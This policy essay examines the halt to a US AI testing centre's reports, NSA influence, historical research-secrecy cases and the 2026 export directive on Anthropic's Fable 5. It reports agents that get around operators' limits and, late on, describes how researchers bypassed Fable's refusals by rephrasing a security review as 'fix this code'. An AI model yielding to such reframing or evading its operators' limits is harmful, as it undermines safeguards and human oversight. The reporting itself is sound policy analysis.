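In October, after the halt, CAISSI joined the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of models. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices deal with AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' limits. They include watching for unexpected behaviour and shutting it down, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. A task group of NIST's consortium, which includes outside organisations, commented on the document.

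The NSA therefore helped write public guidance on models that do things nobody asked for, a safety problem even without an attacker. This is evidence that its involvement does not always mean secrecy or a narrow interest in hackers. But general advice is easier to publish than test results, because it reveals nothing about any company's model and does not embarrass anyone.

Assessments of models had not resumed by late November. In mid-November, the latest one on NIST's news list was the July report on Kimi K3. That list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report, but the centre's own page still listed GLM-5.2 under its news on 24 November. The Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too broad because the centre published reports in July and guidance in October. On American models, though, the public has had only comparison scores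 and work that outside partners released, such as Scale's DualChem results.

### Separating security agencies from the White House

The NSA's clear, formal power over the threshold is the strongest American example of a security agency gaining control over part of the testing of frontier models. But this power covers only hacking, and the president, who granted it, can revoke it just as easily.

Other people made the decisions that most restricted access to particular models in the summer of 2026. Transformer describes the order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly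 received a briefing on what it could do, but the results seem to have made little difference. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

Five Democratic senators also treated access as a matter for politicians. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that on 3 August they asked the administration to explain its "approach to limiting access to advanced AI models". Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to six officials, none of whom runs a defence or intelligence agency: the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, Wiles, Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

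Cairncross's part in the publication halt is hard to classify. It could count as security-agency influence because he is responsible for national cyber-security. But he works in the White House for the president, and the Journal's sources did not say that the NSA had asked for the halt. It is probably best to say that a White House official stopped the reports for both security and administrative reasons. The most direct evidence would be the instruction itself, with the names of the people who asked for it.

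The distinction became harder to draw in October with Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Two of its four leaders come from security agencies: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer. The other two are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. But the whole force reports to Trump and Wiles in the president's own office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

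Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) in November about CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Such an informal arrangement can change what the centre publishes without leaving an order that Congress could ask to see.

CAISI is also easy to pressure because it is small. It had about $15 million for the year, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, and neither the companies nor other agencies have to do what it says. AISI has nearly six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, by Transformer's count. In the documents where OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several weaknesses, they credit CAISI with none.

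AISI works closely with the NCSC, and a former GCHQ official ran it for almost a year, yet it kept publishing assessments of American models. Contact with intelligence agencies was evidently not enough to stop publication. In Washington, the people who could restart CAISI's reports appear to be in the White House. Budd addressed his letter to two of them, Cairncross and Kratsios, and copied the NSA's director.

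## What secrecy and intelligence influence did to earlier research

The halt to CAISI's reports began in June 2026, too recently for anyone to measure how much it has harmed other researchers, but four older disputes have ended. In the 1970s the NSA tried to limit what American academics published about codes, and in the 2000s it persuaded NIST, now CAISI's parent, to keep a suspect method in a security standard. The US Patent Office kept more than 11,000 inventions secret during the Second World War. In 2011 a government advisory board asked two journals to leave out how scientists had made bird flu spread between mammals.

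### The NSA and academic cryptography

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Hellman's group was due to present more work at Cornell University in October 1977, according to Stanford CIS. Before the meeting, Joseph Meyer wrote to the organisers, a professional society called the IEEE, warning that the talks might break arms-export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address in the letter.

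The IEEE went ahead with the conference, and the government did nothing. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would have to defend them. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, so his letter is weak evidence of NSA policy, but the law was vague enough for a letter from one employee to worry people at the conference.

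The government then issued official secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus, had invented an encryption device. In 1978, six months after the university applied for a patent, the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disobeying. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, government files later showed that the NSA was responsible for the scrambler order and that an Army reviewer had advised against it. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' order in October.

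The NSA also took an interest in research grants, and in 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF). An NSF officer agreed to send the NSA proposals on cryptography for review but said that the NSF would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key method. Inman wrote that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and the NSA suggested that both men apply to it for funding instead. If they had, the agency would probably have had more say over what they published.

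The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest anyway. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a milder version. The negotiations delayed his grant until September 1981. MIT argued that the clause was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

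The NSA had reasons to worry about academic discoveries. It was designing code equipment to last until 2030, and some machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War. A discovery could make an old machine unsafe years before the government could replace it, or give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not break. Wallerstein also gives the opposing argument, that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

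Public-key cryptography turned out to matter far more to the public than anyone could have shown in 1977. Bomgardner writes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, published by the NSA's own history centre, that it is now the foundation of most security protocols people regularly use. The agency added Diffie to its Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020. The BBC's *Geeks v government* suggests that silencing the academics might have prevented the internet as we know it, which may be too strong, since someone abroad could have published the same idea. But a delay of even a few years would have been expensive.

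### Voluntary review and the Corson panel

In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a group of nine, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Instead, the group proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal had to comply.

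By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a national-security problem in two, and all sides were satisfied with how those were resolved. Davida, the only member of the group to vote against the scheme, had feared that it would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA feared that one "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do serious damage. The count of two in 46 doesn't show how great that risk was, because researchers with the most sensitive results may have been the least willing to submit them.

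In 1982, a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, reported on whether the Soviet Union was gaining from open American science. The Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but *Scientific Communication and National Security* found a strong consensus that universities and open publication accounted for "very little" of it. The panel had also received secret intelligence and produced a classified version of one subpanel's report, so it did not rely only on what academics said about themselves.

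The panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

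Some research would meet all four criteria without justifying classification. The government could then ask for 60 days to review a paper and suggest changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count such restrictions. President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research, NSDD-189, later took a similar position.

The last condition would rule out much secrecy about AI models whose weights anyone can download, because a researcher in Beijing can repeat a test of GLM-5.2 as easily as one in Boston. It would rule out far less secrecy about what a broker learns from testing an unreleased American model, because nobody else can run those tests.

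### Dual_EC_DRBG and NIST's trust in the NSA

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

This generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a type of curve. At each step it multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the result. It also multiplies *P* by *s* to get the next secret number. Multiplying a point is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from the result, so the output should reveal nothing.

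Suppose, however, that whoever picked the constants first chose a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person can multiply an output, *sQ*, by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result gives the generator's next secret number, which is enough to compute every later output. This is a trapdoor, a hidden way for anyone who knows *d* to defeat the security. The output leaves out 16 bits, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

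The NSA supplied the recommended constants and said it had generated them in a secure, classified way. In 2005, members of an industry committee that was drafting a parallel standard, and to which NIST belonged, learned that a trapdoor was possible. In 2006, researchers also found that the output was slightly biased. Discarding more digits of the output would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical, because an attacker would have had too many possibilities to try. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted its word.

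NIST added a method for generating other constants but recommended the NSA's, and companies that wanted government validation had to include the NSA's constants. NIST kept the generator as it was because the Defense Department already used it and NIST thought a trapdoor was unlikely. After a columnist raised the possibility of a trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers needed to exploit one and had no plans to withdraw the generator.

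In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew its support in April 2014. More than 50 validated products included the generator, and some versions of a well-known software library from the company RSA used it by default. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) nevertheless says that few products used it because experts had long distrusted it.

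NIST (2014) published the individual reports of outside specialists who reviewed what had gone wrong. One of them was Rivest, whose grant the NSA had questioned in 1980. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt to weaken the generator. They agreed that NIST had made serious mistakes. Felten concluded that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment" and said it should have removed the generator even if it had known the NSA was honest, because suspicion alone would discourage people from using the standard.

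NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether the method had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard should include a method that could have one. The staff had no specialist in this type of mathematics at the time and concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood better.

Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and none of the reviewers told it to stop. In the 1970s the NSA strengthened an earlier encryption standard against an attack that academics discovered only years later, but it also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the standard. The reviewers' committee advised NIST to hire enough experts to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and to use outside academics where its own knowledge was limited. Vint Cerf of Google wrote that the NSA must have no veto. Lipner wanted NIST to publish an unclassified evaluation of each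 new standard, even if the NSA had also done a classified one, and to take disputes to the White House.

NIST was a civilian agency, and the standard was unclassified. The NSA had influence because NIST lacked expertise and agreed not to examine a secret. NIST's AI centre could repeat the mistake if it accepted the NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability without the staff or information to check it. Lipner's remedy would apply there too, though his advice to escalate disputes would help less when the pressure comes from the White House.

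### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

In the cryptography and Dual_EC_DRBG cases, we can't observe what would have happened without the NSA. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) had thousands of inventions to compare. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and it did so for about one in every 25 applications during the war, including some for radar and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1941 might have stayed secret for four years and a similar one filed in early 1945 for only a few months.

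Gross found 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications in government archives. Inventors had received patents on 6,353 of them by 1979. He compared these with other patents of the same type and filing year, including 13,131 that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. This subset matters because officials tended to pick important inventions, which other inventors would have cited more often anyway. He left out Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret after the war.

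Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that became secret, using only firms that had patents before the war and at least one secrecy order during it. Firms with a higher share were less likely to patent in the same field afterwards, and this lasted until at least 1960. A firm whose share was 50 percentage points higher was about 13.5 points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the drop was about 33.5 points. Gross found no clear effect on large firms or on those with contracts from the government's wartime research office.

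Later inventors also built less on inventions that had been secret for longer. Among firms without such contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. The gap appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause people to forget the originals. Contractors' patents showed no such gap, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted firms.

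The orders do seem to have kept technology out of print. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in other patents and in scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents became no more common than words from open ones, but then their use jumped. Almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as terms from open patents.

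This shows that the public did not read about the inventions, but word counts cannot show whether spies learned of them. The costs are uncertain too. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, and citation records begin only in 1947. The fields with the most secrecy orders also grew quickly after the war, so the damage to American invention as a whole may have been small.

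For access brokers, the most useful result is that small firms without a government customer changed direction, while firms that worked with the government carried on. An academic group with no cleared partner resembles the small firms. If officials kept its finding about a model secret for two years, the group might move to another subject permanently.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The strongest case for restriction concerns H5N1, a bird-flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both studies, and the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

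In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not order this, but the journals held the papers back while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

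The government never found a workable way to share the details selectively. The research was unclassified, the scientists who needed the details worked in many countries, and officials would have had to decide quickly whom to trust. In February a group made up mostly of flu specialists met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March 2012 and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority no longer thought the papers would immediately enable someone to cause harm. They also gave weight to new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in the wild. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he received in April. Both papers were in print by the end of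 June.

The reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong. The board was judging revised papers with new information, and a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The absence of any known attack based on the papers also proves little, since such an attack would be very rare. One mistake can spread a pathogen around the world, so a small risk may justify a delay of several months. Most of the board's difficulty came from having no system for sharing sensitive details when the papers arrived. A broker can avoid this by vetting outside specialists before it has a dangerous result to show them.

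### Dangerous details and general knowledge

| Information | What an attacker could gain | Who else needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Codes that the NSA might not break | Anyone protecting private data |
| How the NSA chose Dual_EC_DRBG's constants | Nothing, if it chose them at random | Everyone deciding whether to trust the standard |
| Wartime radar and chemical inventions | Designs to copy | American firms working on similar problems |
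| Methods of the H5N1 studies | Help in making a dangerous virus | Scientists tracking wild strains |

Only the H5N1 methods and some of the wartime inventions were details that could directly help an attacker. Public-key cryptography was general knowledge, and those who wanted to restrict it greatly underestimated its civilian uses. Secrecy about Dual_EC_DRBG protected only the NSA, because if the constants were random, the agency could have proved it without helping an attacker, and if they were not, every user needed to know.

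A broker's report on a model can contain both the wording that defeats a biology safeguard, which resembles the H5N1 methods, and findings closer to general knowledge, such as that a safeguard fails or a standard test is unreliable. The H5N1 board tried to separate these two kinds of information and found that health officials needed some of the details as well, so a broker should expect hard cases even with a good rule for separating them.

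Voluntary review worked best in cryptography, and Wallerstein gives reasons to doubt that it would work as well elsewhere. The field had only a few dozen researchers, who produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the work because it used cryptography itself, and few papers caused the agency problems. The National Academies panel likewise thought the model was unlikely to suit other fields. Conflict also continued in cryptography, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the NSA's review of papers for open meetings among the causes.

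AI research as a whole is far too large for this kind of review. But very few teams test unreleased models with their safeguards off, so a security agency could review those teams' reports on roughly the terms that cryptographers accepted. The agency would have 60 days for its review and would give reasons, and the broker would make the final decision. The halt to CAISI's assessments of American models has already lasted much longer than 60 days.

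## Screening researchers by clearance and nationality

Researchers need permission for early or deep access to a frontier model, and a broker may refuse it because of their nationality, where they have lived or their lack of a security clearance. American cryptographers in the 1980s could ignore the NSA's advice and publish anyway because they could do their research without anyone's permission.

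Clearance and nationality requirements exclude different people. A Canadian with an American green card normally can't get a US security clearance, but US export rules treat her much like a citizen. A British citizen who has just spent four years abroad meets the nationality requirement for government work in London but may have trouble with the vetting.

### British vetting

The lowest level of British vetting, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal record. The Counter-Terrorist Check normally requires three years' recent residence in Britain. The Security Check, for regular work with secret material, normally requires five years, and Developed Vetting, for frequent work with top-secret material, requires ten. Vetting officers can make exceptions. The residence rules exist because officers need records to check and can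 seldom get good ones from abroad.

These rules sometimes favour foreigners over citizens. An Indian engineer who has worked in London for six years meets the usual residence requirement for the Security Check, while a British researcher who has just finished a doctorate at Stanford may not.

In its 2024 and 2025 job advertisements, AISI required the baseline check and strongly preferred candidates eligible for the Counter-Terrorist Check. Some posts required stricter vetting. AISI also encouraged applications from people who did not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. A foreign specialist could therefore do much of AISI's work, though probably not all of its work with intelligence or defence bodies.

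AISI's grants have no citizenship requirement, but if a British university uses a grant to hire a researcher from abroad, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme may apply. Under this scheme, many foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to work on subjects with possible military uses, including computer science and AI. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and a few other European countries are exempt, but Chinese, Indian and Iranian citizens are not.

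The Foreign Office refused 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures The Guardian published in 2023. Part of the rise came after the government extended the scheme, which had covered mainly students, to researchers in 2021. The figures include every subject on the list, so they don't show how many AI researchers the scheme stopped.

### American clearances and federal laboratories

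The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens, so even a permanent resident who has lived in the country for 20 years cannot get an ordinary one. An agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise a limited authorisation for a particular project, but not at the top-secret level. Citizens who apply have to account for about ten years of homes, jobs and foreign contacts, which investigators may take months to check.

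Foreign researchers have also faced uncertainty at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, even in work that needs no clearance. In February 2026, Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* reported plans to limit foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to two years, with a possible third. NIST's acting director would have to personally approve each agreement.

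Reviews would start in March with people from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and finish by the end of the year with Britons, Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the limit would stop foreign students from finishing doctorates at NIST and hurt American companies that send foreign researchers there.

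NIST then appeared to retreat. Boulder Reporting Lab reported that NIST's acting director emailed researchers on 6 March to say there was no explicit ban on any nationality and no "mandated time limit or cap". The email was the first written account of the policies that researchers had received. By then, NIST had already changed some people's agreements, and any foreign student who had to decide in February whether to look for another laboratory had to rely on rumours.

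The Energy Department's laboratories lend weapons specialists to CAISI for AI testing. A December 2024 law generally bars the three nuclear-weapons laboratories from admitting citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to non-public areas without a waiver. The department's other laboratories review foreign researchers individually. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that Energy officials described such risk-based reviews to Congress alongside colleagues from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health.

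### How a deemed export works

US export rules can keep a foreign researcher from seeing controlled technology without anyone vetting her. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its California office, the law treats this as an export to the country where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

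Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and on the person's nationality, employer and intended use, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*. The company does not need one for American citizens or permanent residents.

Until 2026 these rules rarely affected people who only used an AI model, because a user who types a question and reads the reply never receives the weights or source code.

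### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive made no exception for allies, so it also covered AISI's British staff.

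Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that foreign employees could also reach the models through their companies' own software. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

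Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited as its legal basis a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

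The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** Export law covers these most clearly, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards.
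- **The answers.** Some could count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for a cyberattack.
- **Any use of the model.** This is the broadest theory and the hardest to defend. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that access to a technology alone does not count as receiving it. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

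The government issued the order after a report that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions that officials may have feared a group linked to China would use the fault to reach Mythos, but no official has confirmed this.

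Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for acting quickly. If officials believed that foreigners could use the fault to get dangerous hacking help, the cautious choice was to stop access before settling the technical argument, because restoring access later would be possible but undoing what people had already learned from the model would not.

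On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter had over 40 signatories by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later more than 100. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they told Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. They also wanted an "open, scientific and transparent process" for future cases, according to DIGIT.

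Katie Moussouris, the one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took software with known or planted flaws and asked Fable to review it for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders need this help, so blocking it would make the model worse at defence without stopping attackers, who could use other models.

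Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in her answer. Anthropic's later tests support her main point, though they also come from the company. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. She was partly wrong that the behaviour could not be fixed. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often, as she had predicted.

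On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), extended this permission to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so a German engineer at a listed company could have access while an American academic at an unlisted university still had none.

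Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. His letter expressly ended the licence requirement for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It had also built the new filter. Neither these commitments nor the filter required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality.

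The government could restrict access this way again. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said that no interagency review preceded the June letter, because such letters do not require one. The widest nationality restriction so far on a frontier model therefore came from a civilian department and needed no approval from a defence or intelligence agency.

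### How many researchers a citizenship rule excludes

The best-known figures on AI researchers measure nationality only indirectly, by where people took their first degree. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. More than 60% had therefore taken it abroad, though some of them have since become American citizens. Visa status is a more direct measure, and according to the NSF, people on temporary visas earned roughly six in ten American doctorates in computer science in the early 2020s.

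About a third of academics at British universities in the early 2020s were foreign nationals, according to the Higher Education Statistics Agency. That figure covers all subjects, and the share in AI is probably higher.

To see how the filters combine, suppose 100 qualified people apply to a broker. The example assumes that:

- 40 are citizens and 60 are foreign nationals.
- One citizen in ten has lived abroad too recently to pass the residence check, and one foreign national in three has lived in the country long enough.
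- A third of those still eligible give up while waiting for a clearance.
- Everyone who waits gets the clearance.

The table shows what happens to the 100 applicants under three possible rules. Under the third, only a quarter of the projects involve dangerous details, citizens and foreigners apply to those projects in the same proportions, and basic checks for the other projects exclude nobody.

| Rule | Left after citizenship check | Left after residence check | Left after the wait |
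|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and a clearance for everyone | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| A clearance for everyone, but no citizenship rule | 100 | 56 | 37 |
| Citizenship and a clearance only for the dangerous quarter | 85 | 84 | 81 |

The citizenship rule reduces admissions the most here. Even if clearances were instant, the first rule would admit only 36 people. If 70 of the applicants were citizens, it would admit 42, so the result depends on how many citizens apply.

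A broker could fill ten places under any of these rules, but might not get the people it most wants. If ten of the 100 applicants are outstanding, and talent is unrelated to nationality or patience, two or three of them on average would pass the first rule. The loss could be worse in a small specialty, where the only two experts on a type of safeguard might both be foreign.

The example also assumes that the rules don't change who applies. In practice, people who expect suspicion or refusal may not apply at all.

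### What the China Initiative did to researchers

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions meant to stop economic espionage for China. Prosecutors charged several academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding rather than with stealing secrets. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that only about a quarter of the 77 cases it identified included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

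Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be higher than the true figures for the whole group.

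The same researchers used the addresses on scientific papers to track where scientists worked. They found that more Chinese-origin scientists were leaving the United States for China, but the number had been rising steadily for years. Better jobs in China and the pandemic could explain some of the later departures.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia et al., 2024) has a better comparison group. It measures the effect of investigations that the National Institutes of Health also began in 2018, using papers that more than 100,000 American scientists published between 2010 and 2021. It compares scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The first group became less productive after 2018, especially when highly cited papers were given more weight. This comparison accounts for changes that affected all international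 research, but not for other changes specific to China, such as its long border closure during the pandemic.

Neither study measured a broker's screening rules, and a criminal investigation is much more frightening than a rejected application, so their results are a poor guide to how many AI researchers a nationality rule would deter. They do suggest that the rule would also deter some people it doesn't formally exclude. A Chinese-born American citizen could pass every check in the example above and still decide not to apply.

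### The case for screening

Nationality is relevant to espionage because a government has more power over its own citizens, especially those with family at home. It can demand help from a researcher who does not want to spy. Vetting officers may also be unable to check a researcher's background if the records are in a hostile country. A broker would be careless to ignore these facts when granting access to the most sensitive material.

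In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. He had copied confidential files to a personal account. Theft of a model's weights could do more lasting harm, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

Some test results also need protection. A US official told AP that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems, and that it found some within hours. The official did not say the model could exploit them that quickly. Few people would object to requiring a clearance to see a list of those weaknesses.

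A citizenship rule is still a weak defence on its own. Edward Snowden was an American citizen with a clearance when he took the NSA's documents. The rule would have kept Ding out, but it would also have kept out many honest engineers, and a system that stopped staff from copying files to personal accounts could have blocked him whatever his nationality. The rule also does little when a visiting researcher can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, because that researcher cannot copy the weights.

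### Narrower tools

A broker can screen researchers by their institutional ties instead of their nationality. *Safeguarding International Science* (Strouse, Saundry and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of NIST's research-security framework, includes a table for judging risk. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, the framework treats links to universities or military bodies in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as signs of high risk. NIST can then take precautions suited to the individual case. GAO's *Research Security* examined this approach before the 2026 dispute. Under such a system, a Chinese citizen who trained in Toronto could be rated a lower risk than a Canadian who works part-time for a Chinese military university.

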